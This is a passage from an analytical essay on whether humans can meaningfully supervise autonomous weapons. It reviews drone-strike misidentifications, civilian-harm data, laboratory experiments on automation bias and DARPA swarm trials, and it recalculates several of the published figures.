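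Hours of following Ahmadi's car also did little to show who was at the house where he parked. Said, the inspector general, found evidence of a child on the video two minutes before the launch (Kaufman and Liebermann, *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*), but he thought the analysts could easily have missed it (The Washington Times, 2021). RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) reports that there were children outside the frame. Both accounts can be right if one child was briefly visible and others never came into view. Said also thought the lack of high-resolution video had contributed (Marguiles, 2025, *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*).

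*‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*, in Coffee or Die, reported that the commander who decided to strike was in Kabul. Being in the same city did not help him much, because he had no intelligence from people on the ground. This was a self-defence strike, and Said warned against generalising from it to other drone strikes, because planned ones usually allow more time to gather intelligence. His caution is fair, but supervisors of autonomous weapons will often have to decide in a hurry too.

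### Ramos and the firefight in Khowst

People at the scene can make the same mistake when several sources agree. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case from August 2009, when Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan. They were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight, and radio intercepts showed the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

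Three reports are much weaker evidence if they are not independent. Suppose each report is four times more likely when the figures are enemies than when they are friends, and the odds start even. If the reports are independent, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, and the chance of shooting friends is under 2 per cent. If the snipers and gunners saw enemies only because the intercepts had told them to expect some, their reports add nothing. The odds are then 4 to 1 and the chance of shooting friends is 20 per cent, although the leader hears the same three reports.

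Ramos concludes that people should keep the decision to kill, because "AI computes; it does not judge". He writes that a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and that soldiers work out which by considering intent and context. His own story is weak support for this, because an experienced leader on the scene, with air support and soldiers he trusted, used his judgment and got it wrong. The strikes in Uruzgan and Kabul also went wrong because people misread intent. The drone-image tests are stronger evidence for his view, because people were clearly better than the best model at working out what was going on.

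A weapon programmed to fire when all three sources agreed would also have fired, so the firefight does not show that a machine should have decided either. Ramos accepts that software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Such software would be checking a person's decision, which is the reverse of human supervision. It suits problems like friendly fire, where a system that has each soldier's position can detect a conflict without interpreting anyone's intentions.

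His case for human control is stronger as a claim about responsibility. He told his commander at once that the decision had been his, and a weapon cannot take responsibility in that way. But someone who only watches a weapon select its targets would find it harder to say the decision was theirs, so his argument supports having a person approve strikes rather than supervise the weapon.

### How often the target is the wrong person

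Lewis has spent years working out how common these mistakes are. He and his colleagues at CNA began by reconstructing friendly-fire incidents, and in 2009 they started applying similar methods to civilian deaths in Afghanistan. They identified how each incident had happened from military records and, where available, press and civil-society reports. By 2022 they had analysed about 2,000 incidents from several wars (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*).

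Lewis and Ilachinski found that in about half of the cases in which civilians died in Afghanistan, US forces had mistaken civilians for the target. The military had assumed that civilians usually died because they were near a genuine target. Lewis and Ilachinski divide these misidentifications into misperception, in which someone's appearance or behaviour seems threatening, and misassociation, in which correct information about an enemy is wrongly linked to a civilian. The Uruzgan strike was mainly a case of misperception. The Kabul strike seems to involve both, because the Americans linked a report about a Corolla to the wrong driver and then misread what he did.

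The figure of one half is the share of known harm that involved misidentification, not the rate at which soldiers misidentify targets. That rate could be one in ten engagements or one in a thousand. The figure covers soldiers at checkpoints and on patrol as well as people watching video. CNA's 2018 report applies it to casualties and the 2022 report to incidents, and the two shares may differ.

The records are uneven. Reliable numbers for Afghanistan began only in 2009, according to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), another of Lewis's reports. He also contributed to an earlier study, the Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), which drew on interviews, two research trips and military data. It described some of the data as mixed in quality and some as nonexistent. The true share of misidentification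 could be higher than half, because a force that kills a farmer and never learns who he was may record him as a fighter.

Lewis concluded in 2018 that putting a human into the decision to fire "does not guarantee a good outcome". He thinks people do more good earlier, for example by learning what normal life in an area looks like before anyone has to decide under pressure. Civilian harm in Afghanistan fell by 20 per cent in the first year after commanders adopted changes based on such analysis. This fits his argument, although other things about the war also changed that year. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, similarly urges the Pentagon not to fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon.

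### What the video leaves out

A drone camera shows only a small area in detail. Operators often zoom in just before they fire, and may then miss people walking into danger. Lewis and Ilachinski report that forces in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding whether to fire. They also suggest software that monitors the edges of the scene and alerts the operator when someone enters, and think such tools might have helped in Kabul.

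People watching a video feed can misidentify even what the camera shows. In November 2015 American forces saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building in Ramadi, Iraq, and struck the building. A military review later found that the object was a child, according to the Pentagon archive that The New York Times obtained.

Drone video is also usually silent, so a viewer cannot hear what people are shouting or which language they speak. In Uruzgan the Americans did have sound, but it came from the phone calls of people who were not in the vehicles they were watching. According to The Week, the drone crew thought these calls proved that the vehicles were carrying insurgents. Linking the calls to the wrong people misled the crew more than silence would have.

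Better cameras and microphones would not supply knowledge of local custom. Lewis and Ilachinski describe soldiers at checkpoints who warned drivers with a green laser. Drivers took green to mean go, and when they kept coming, the soldiers fired. In another case, from February 2010, an American sniper shot a man who climbed out of a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon. Afghan police standing with the snipers then realised that he was a local farmer. Their knowledge could have saved him, but nobody used it before the shot.

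Local partners seem to help. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that operations with Afghan forces tended to cause fewer civilian casualties than those international forces carried out alone. Commanders may have chosen different missions for joint operations, so language and local knowledge may not explain all the difference. The presence of local people alone is not enough. The team at Khod had Afghan soldiers and police with it, but the people interpreting the video were in Nevada and Florida.

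Lewis also compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan, using classified data from mid-2010 to mid-2011, according to the blog emptywheel. The international-relations blog Duck of Minerva quotes the finding that drone strikes were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties. This is evidence against the idea that being able to watch for hours makes a strike safe, but it does not prove that the video was to blame, because the two kinds of aircraft may have flown different missions.

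### When more time helps

Lewis and Ilachinski describe an attack helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and suspected that they were planting a bomb. The crew did not need to fire at once, so they flew round to look from another position and saw that the two were children. The extra minutes helped because the crew used them to get a view that could prove the suspicion wrong. The Americans in Uruzgan had hours, but spent much of that time looking for weapons in the same kind of imagery.

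A viewer who has time should therefore look for what she would expect to see if the people were harmless. She needs observations for which r in the formula is well below 1. A small child climbing out of a car is one, and a convoy that keeps driving away from the troops it is suspected of attacking is probably another.

Someone who finds such evidence also has to get it to the person deciding. After a strike near El Buur in Somalia in 2018, a US military investigation found that analysts had felt pressure to work quickly. *Attachment 3-2*, from the records published by The Intercept, recommends putting accuracy before speed, reporting any discrepancy at any stage of a strike, and letting anyone in the operations centre speak up. These recommendations would also have suited the Uruzgan strike, where the analysts' doubts became weaker as the crew passed them on, but they don't show that people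 would follow them under pressure.

If an autonomous weapon's software displays the label "hostile vehicle" before the supervisor has looked at the picture, the label may affect how she interprets the passengers' behaviour, as the intercepts did in Uruzgan. Laboratory experiments on deference to machines test how strong this effect is. Unlike the analysts in Florida, she could stop the strike herself if she noticed a child, without first having to convince a drone crew and a captain.

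## Experiments on people deciding with machine advice

Laboratory tests of how far people defer to machines have produced very different results. In experiments at a Californian university, people who had decided whether a target was hostile usually changed their minds when a robot disagreed, even though its answers were random. In an Australian experiment, officer cadets watching video did about equally well whether the software's labels were right, wrong or missing. The difference matters because an autonomous weapon has already classified something as a target by the time its supervisor looks at it, and she has to decide whether to believe the classification.

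Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, which is an error of omission. People sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which is known as algorithm aversion. Crews using the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems have relied too much on the machine in some cases and rejected good advice in others.

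### A robot that answered at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to imagine controlling an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Every photograph had a tick for enemies or a tilde (~) for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, which contradicted theirs in half of the rounds regardless of who was right. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

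The robot warned participants beforehand that it could make mistakes. Nobody found out during the task whether an answer was correct.

| | Laboratory, 135 students | Online, 423 US adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
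| Firing decisions that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the laboratory rounds where the robot disagreed with the participant, someone who ignored it would have stayed at about 72 per cent accuracy, while someone who always gave way would have dropped to about 28 per cent. Participants' actual accuracy was about halfway between the two. Online, it was closer to the result of always giving way.

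These falls in accuracy apply only to rounds in which the robot disagreed. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a press summary from the researchers' university, suggests that the overall accuracy of final answers fell to about 50 per cent. It also says that about two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds, but the paper reports the share of disagreements that ended in a change of mind.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid robot that had facial expressions, and in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. This makes the result more relevant to weapons, whose operators will see labels on a screen.

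In both experiments, people were less willing to change their answer from "ally" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "ally", which is mildly reassuring for civilians. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be more resistant to bad advice to harm someone than to bad advice to hold back.

### When it makes sense to defer

Changing an answer because a machine disagrees is not always a mistake. Suppose a target is equally likely to be civilian or military, a person is right with probability p, and a machine is right with probability q. If their errors are independent and they disagree, then

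odds that the person is right = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − q) ÷ q]

The person should therefore accept the machine's answer when q is larger than p. Holbrook's robot had a q of 0.5, so participants should have ignored it, but they had no way of knowing its q. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Given those ratings, it was reasonable for them to change their answers, but they were mistaken to rate an untested machine so highly.

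People were also more likely to defer to the machine when they were unsure. In the laboratory, those who changed an answer had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a supervisor is right about 80 per cent of targets and the weapon is right about 95 per cent. By the formula, she has only a 17 per cent chance of being right when they disagree, so always trusting the weapon would serve her well on average. It would also let through every one of the weapon's errors. She can do better only by noticing when her own evidence is unusually strong. If she can plainly read "school" on a minibus and is 99.5 per cent sure that it is civilian, her chance of being right if the weapon disagrees rises to 91 per cent. Supervision therefore depends on her knowing which of her own judgments to trust, as well as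 on how good the weapon is.

### Friendly and enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's by checking a set of visible features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. They then usually received advice, right or wrong at random, from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Participants were told that the adviser was either extensively tested or still in testing.

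People switched answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's answer, so it is not directly comparable with Holbrook's far higher rates. If about half of the advice contradicted people, and almost nobody abandoned an answer that the adviser supported, the rate after a disagreement would be about 46 per cent. Not every switch was an error, since about half of the advice was right.

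Reliance on the algorithm rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, measured by a score combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted switching rate was 20 per cent for people with the lowest score, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The fall at the top is less certain than these figures suggest because few people had high scores, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

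People were three or four percentage points more likely to change their answers after the algorithm's recommendation when the rounds were harder. More skilled people changed their answers less often. Those who got every practice round right did so after 18 per cent of recommendations, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

The effect of trust is harder to interpret. People who distrusted AI in general switched less often, and whether the algorithm was well tested made little difference to them. People with above-average trust paid more attention to its testing. However, in regressions that also account for knowledge, age and education, the coefficient on sentiment towards AI is negative. If higher scores mean warmer feelings, this suggests that more trusting people switched slightly less often.

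### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also no older than 25 and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the right answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of all rounds with AI advice, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. These rates are low partly because the AI was right about half the time. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Even these rates understate how often people gave up a correct answer, because some of the wrong advice matched a mistake they had already made.

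The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, while civilians of the same age switched almost as often in either case. This is good evidence that the cadets were paying attention to reliability.

The study of West Point cadets is weaker evidence that military training protects people from automation bias. West Point selects its students, the cadets in the study volunteered, and they got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The civilians also took the test three years earlier and came from nine countries. The adjusted comparison accounts for practice scores and background in AI, but it cannot separate what West Point taught the cadets from the qualities that got them admitted.

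The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 44 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45 per cent for civilians. These figures are probably misleading because they seem to include every easier round in which the AI was right and the participant did not switch. Many participants would not have switched because they had already given the right answer. The researchers counted 229 cases of aversion among cadets in 516 rounds with AI advice. Only about half of the advice was right, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe of people who could usually identify the aircraft themselves.

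### Australian cadets and an odd-looking camera

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues used filmed scenes, which are closer to what an operator might see. In 2024 they tested 54 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy with clear video, then another 27 with darker, blurred video. Each cadet played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a reconnaissance team and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. An approaching person produced a rifle or handgun in half of the scenes they filmed, and a camera or phone in the rest. The cadets could click to shoot, but only after positively identifying hostile intent.

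Some clips had labels imitating those of object-recognition software, and the researchers made some of these labels false. The labels had no statistically significant effect. In clear video, cadets made the right decision 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with none and 75.9 per cent with false ones. In blurred video, the figures were 69.4, 66.7 and 72.2 per cent. The paper presents these as results for the rifle and camera clips alone, but their averages match the overall rates for all clips.

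The samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for the difference in accuracy between correct and false labels in clear video, and about 12 points in blurred video. A false label could therefore have lowered accuracy by several points without the researchers detecting it. They would probably have detected a loss of about 20 points, as in Holbrook's experiments.

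The object in the person's hands mattered far more. For a person in military clothing with a false label, the researchers' model puts the chance of a correct decision in clear video at 93.7 per cent when the person held a rifle and 32.1 per cent when the person held the camera, which had an unusual shape. In blurred video, the figures were 87.3 and 19.6 per cent. The model therefore predicts that cadets would shoot about two-thirds of those holding the camera in clear video and four-fifths in blurred video.

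The paper nevertheless concludes that cadets tended to hesitate before shooting. It bases this on a chart that gives accuracy rates of 96.1 per cent for withholding fire and 68.9 per cent for shooting in clear video. The text describes these as the results for unarmed and armed people respectively. But according to its caption, the chart groups results by what the participant decided, which would mean that 96.1 per cent of decisions to hold fire and 68.9 per cent of decisions to shoot were correct.

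The overall accuracy of 77.6 per cent shows which reading is correct. About half of the people in the clips were armed, so on the paper's reading the overall figure should be close to the average of 96.1 and 68.9, which is 82.5. On the caption's reading, if s is the share of decisions that were shots, then

0.689s + 0.961(1 − s) = 0.776

so s is 0.68. Cadets therefore shot in about 68 per cent of clips although only about half of the people were armed. The same figures imply that they were right about 97 per cent of armed people and 59 per cent of unarmed ones. In blurred video the equivalent figures are about 92 and 48 per cent. This fits the model's result for the camera, and it means that the cadets were too ready to shoot.

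Much of this depends on one strange-looking prop. With a phone in place of a gun, modelled accuracy fell only from 91.9 to 86.4 per cent in clear video, but in blurred video it fell from 95.9 to 73.8 per cent. The experiment tested whether cadets recognised hostile intent, which is narrower than the principle of distinction. An enemy soldier taking photographs is normally a lawful target, but the cadets' orders told them not to shoot him.

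Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, offer some reasons why the labels had so little effect. The researchers had told the cadets that labels could be wrong, and people generally prefer what they can see for themselves. Many cadets also said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing one mistake, which protected them from false labels but meant they gained little from correct ones. The cadets were usually confident in their decisions, even wrong ones, so they had little reason to look for help.

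### Radiologists and a machine with a good record

Bad advice can mislead people even when the image is clear. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists thought was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

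*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the machine's suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced and 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. Part of the gap arises because correct suggestions help, but the radiologists were trained specialists with the evidence in front of them, so the experiment is strong evidence of automation bias.

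| Experiment | View of the target | What people knew about the machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, students and online adults | Symbol shown for 0.65 seconds, then removed | It said it could err, but people got no feedback | Changed 58–67% of answers when it disagreed |
| Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets | Partly hidden aircraft, with features to check | How thoroughly developers had tested it | Switched to a wrong answer in about 8% of easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
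| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, Australian cadets | Video lasting about 20 seconds | Labels could be wrong, and some visibly were | No significant effect on accuracy |
| Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists | Full mammogram | Its first ten suggestions were correct | 20–46% correct when it was wrong |

The percentages in the table measure different things, so they are not directly comparable. Still, the differences make sense if people weigh how well they can judge the target themselves against how reliable the machine seems. Holbrook's participants had little to judge by except a fading memory. The Australian cadets could watch the scene and had seen the software fail. The radiologists could study the image, but many of them apparently trusted the machine's record more than their own reading.

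A supervisor may be in much the same position as the radiologists. An army will probably not field a weapon that is obviously wrong half the time, so she will usually have watched it identify many targets correctly before it makes a serious mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Experiments with obviously unreliable software may therefore underestimate how much a supervisor would defer to a reliable weapon.

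### Missing what the machine does not flag

People can also miss a problem because they have come to rely on a machine to point it out. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some students an automated aid that announced important events, while others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to announce an event that was visible on the gauges, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the same events among students without it. A supervisor whose display highlights "possible civilians" could likewise stop looking for civilians it fails to highlight.

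A person who watches a machine work may also have poorer situation awareness than someone doing the work, meaning a weaker grasp of what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make decisions about a car journey with different amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. Those who had worked under full automation took longer to make decisions after the failure. They also understood the situation less well than people who had worked manually, although they had noticed the basic facts about as well. The equivalent for a weapon's supervisor would be seeing three small figures beside a truck without considering that they might be children.

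Attention also declines during a long watch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. He had servicemen watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small, regular jumps and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second, after which performance changed little for the rest of the two-hour watch. His participants had 24 double jumps an hour to look for, whereas a supervisor might go weeks without seeing a mistaken target.

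Software that points out possible targets does not necessarily solve this problem. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested such cues in a simulated search for undersea threats. The cues did not improve detection when people were alert, but detection with cues held up when people were tired. Tired participants were more confident when they reported a threat that was not there. A tired supervisor who made that mistake might let a strike on a harmless object go ahead without checking again.

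### Symbols, students and simulated killing

Abstract symbols let researchers know the right answer and control how hard it is to find. Holbrook's ticks and tildes are useful for measuring how people respond to disagreement when they are unsure, but they can't measure whether people can recognise a civilian, because the participants were remembering a symbol, not interpreting a scene. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task was not meant to model military targeting.

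The setting may also have encouraged people to defer to the robot. The humanoid robot thanked participants who changed their minds and repeated its objection to those who didn't. Participants had no other source to consult, whereas a real operator might zoom in, wait or call a colleague. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, likewise criticises earlier experiments on moral advice in general for relying on brief encounters and dilemmas with only two options.

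Students and online volunteers lack an operator's training, and the cadets' results suggest that this could matter a great deal. Cadets are not experienced operators either. Few of the Australian participants had used a remote weapon, and only four of the 81 reported any combat experience. Real operators know their equipment better, but they also work long shifts, answer to superiors and may have friends under fire. We can't tell from these experiments whether these differences would, overall, make operators defer to the machine more or less.

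Researchers cannot ethically put real lives at stake in these experiments. Holbrook's team tried to make participants take the task seriously by showing them pictures of civilians, including children, and the aftermath of a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so that refusing to fire would not be a safe choice. Participants said afterwards that they had taken the task seriously, and their greater reluctance to reclassify allies as enemies supports this. These results do not show how participants would behave if the people were real. Fear of killing a child might make an operator more careful, or more eager to shift some of the responsibility to a machine.

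### Advice is not the same as a veto

In the experiments on drones and remote weapons, nothing happened to the target unless the participant chose to fire, so the participant's role was closer to approving a strike than to supervising an autonomous weapon. The Australian cadets were eager to shoot, but that does not show they would have failed to stop a weapon from shooting. Holbrook's participants never had to interrupt a strike already under way.

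The aircraft experiments have a similar limitation. Kahn and colleagues note that they could measure only errors of commission, because participants could not revise an answer without receiving advice. Errors of omission are at least as important for a supervisor, who may get no alert that a particular target needs a second look.

*Don't blame me* (2026) comes closer to testing a veto. Participants oversaw a drone in ten 40-second videos. When a critical situation arose, a sound signalled that control was passing to them. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and they had up to seven seconds to choose one of several actions or reject them all. Afterwards they rated how morally responsible they felt. This captures some of the time pressure of supervision, but participants were alerted when they needed to pay attention, and the danger was a drone crash, not a civilian's death.

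None of these experiments tested whether people could read a word in a foreign language or recognise a surrender in time to stop a weapon. A direct test would show operators a series of targets that a simulated weapon was about to strike, with a few civilians among them. Only some operators would know the local language. Researchers would count the wrongful strikes each group stopped and the lawful strikes it stopped by mistake. The sessions would need to be long and the weapon's errors rare, since frequent errors would teach the operators to expect them.

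### Whether training and interface design reduced error

Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to rate the mammogram correctly, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The West Point results are also encouraging, although they do not show which part of the cadets' education, if any, made the difference.

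An experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) provides better evidence on training. They taught 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the computer make a mistake during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others. The researchers thought such training would reduce complacency but might not eliminate it. Armies could similarly include a weapon's known errors in training. The Australian study suggests a possible drawback, since cadets who saw a label fail said they stopped trusting correct labels too.

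One promising change to the interface is to have people judge a target before they see the machine's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this with 150 people in Spain who decided whether defendants were guilty. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgment. However, Holbrook's participants also answered before hearing from the robot, and they still usually changed their answers when it disagreed. Judging first may keep the machine from influencing what people notice, but they can still abandon their own judgment once they see its answer.

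Holbrook and colleagues suggest other ways of making people think before they defer, such as showing a recommendation only when someone asks for it. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. The benefit may not carry over to a supervisor with a few seconds to stop a strike, because the measures work by slowing people down and an autonomous weapon does not wait for its supervisor unless it is designed to.

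The Australian results suggest that clearer video may help more than correct labels. Overall accuracy was 77.6 per cent with clear video and 69.4 per cent with blurred video, a larger difference than correct labels made in either round. Most of this difference came from decisions about unarmed people, whom the cadets correctly spared about 59 per cent of the time in clear video and 48 per cent in blurred video. The comparison is imperfect because different cadets took part in each round.

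## How many weapons or targets one person can supervise

The experiments on machine advice showed people one target at a time, but armies want autonomous weapons partly so that one person can oversee many of them. In 2021, single operators directed swarms of about a hundred robots or more through a mock town in the United States by giving orders to whole groups. But a supervisor has to judge separately whether each target is civilian, so her work grows with every target. If each judgment takes 90 seconds, one person can probably handle 20 to 30 an hour before long delays build up.

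### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Two teams built swarms of small drones and ground robots that searched buildings and looked for a "high-value target" in army training towns. For the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN had 139 drones and 44 ground robots (Brown and Adams, 2023, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*). On the rival team, from Northrop Grumman, one user controlled 84 drones and 90 ground robots (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*).

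Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the two people who took turns commanding the Raytheon swarm. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset showing a model of the town with an icon for each robot. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Every five seconds, software combined these readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted 60 or more as overload.

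The commanders were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1 per cent, which is about half an hour out of 17 hours. (The paper gives 3.2 per cent, apparently the ratio of overloaded to normal estimates.) Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts. It was most frequent during 35 minutes when important visitors were watching, reaching 16 per cent of estimates. The longest spell, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to direct about 30 simulated robots. Equipment faults can evidently strain a commander more than a large swarm does.

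Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but the study measured workload and did not score the missions or count what the commanders missed. Both commanders had also helped to develop the system. No eye tracker would fit inside the headset, so for visual workload the researchers used an average from a model of someone supervising a single drone. This is a serious gap, because a supervisor's job is largely visual.

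The figure of 100 robots includes simulated ones. On the visitors' day, the commander launched 74 different physical robots in the first 35 minutes, and the team later added 30 simulated robots to bring the total to 103. When the team set out 140 physical robots two days later, both commanders shared the work. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and relayed messages throughout. Northrop Grumman's 174 robots are better evidence that one person can direct more than 100 physical machines.

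### What the commander did not have to judge

The commander chose manoeuvres for groups of robots. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play in American football. If the commander ordered a building search, for example, the software assigned four drones to look at the walls and a fifth to look at the roof. The drones then planned their own routes.

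DARPA represented people and objects with AprilTags, printed black-and-white squares that work like simple QR codes. The organisers decided the status of every tagged person or object before the robots took off, so nobody had to work out who was a civilian. Adams and colleagues describe tags for non-combatants, hostile fighters, explosives and high-value targets, and report that the organisers still used tags in the final exercise. A robot's camera read the number on a tag, the software looked it up in a table, and the matching icon appeared on the commander's map. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues (2022) describe a screen from the same programme that listed each tag's type, such as "medic" or "civilian".

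The commander could hardly have checked a real person's status. The Raytheon team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots kept losing contact. Robots inside buildings could not send video. A supervisor in that position could not tell civilians from lawful targets, because she would not see signs such as a raised hand or a painted word. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognising real objects could produce more errors than reading tags and might increase the commander's workload.

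The commanders sometimes had to select robots one by one, and they found it hard. On one early shift, the software assigned both real and simulated drones to the same order, so a commander had to pick out only the simulated ones, knowing that launching a real drone by mistake could endanger the safety crew. The commander described feeling "red lined" by this kind of work. Both commanders said selecting individual robots increased their workload, and one said it left no attention for higher-level tasks. These are two people's recollections, but they suggest that checking items individually removes much of the advantage of commanding a group. The commander's task was also easier than a weapon supervisor's would be, because the display marked which drones were simulated.

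OFFSET therefore shows that one person can supervise the movements of a large swarm, but it provides no evidence that one person can supervise whether that many weapons tell civilians from lawful targets.

### The standard estimate and its weakness

Engineers use "fan-out" to estimate how many robots one person can manage. Taranta and colleagues give the usual formula:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

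Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to attend to it. If a robot can work alone for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, each cycle lasts 630 seconds, so one person can manage 21 robots (630 ÷ 30).

One person can supervise more robots when each robot can work longer without attention, or when a single order directs a whole group. Meyer and colleagues, for example, built a touchscreen on which the operator shades the areas that the swarm should explore or avoid, which takes the same effort for five robots as for 50.

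Neither improvement helps much with distinction. A weapon might fly and navigate for hours without help, but a supervisor who must check every target has to attend to it whenever it finds a possible one. Suppose each judgment takes 90 seconds. Over a busy road where each weapon finds a possible target every ten minutes, the fan-out is nearly eight (690 ÷ 90). Over an empty sea where each finds one every ten hours, it is about 400 (36,090 ÷ 90). The weapon and the supervisor are the same in both cases, so a fixed limit on weapons per person would be too strict at sea or too lax over the road.

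Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula leaves out what happens when several weapons need attention at once. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested a related problem, changes in the number of drones a person has to watch. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, in which one drone disappeared, and asked what colour it had been. People were less accurate when the swarm had grown by eight drones since the previous clip than when its size had stayed the same. Changes of two or four drones had no clear effect on accuracy. A supervisor might likewise do worse if a quiet screen suddenly filled with targets, though the participants were online volunteers doing a much simpler task.

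*FleetScape* (2026) also focuses on the drones themselves. Researchers paused a simulated flight over a city centre and asked experienced pilots which buildings had drones working on them and how many drones had stopped. Both experiments used unarmed drones, and neither asked participants to decide whether anyone was a lawful target. A useful experiment would vary the number of proposed strikes per hour and count how many wrongful ones each person stopped.

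### How a queue builds up

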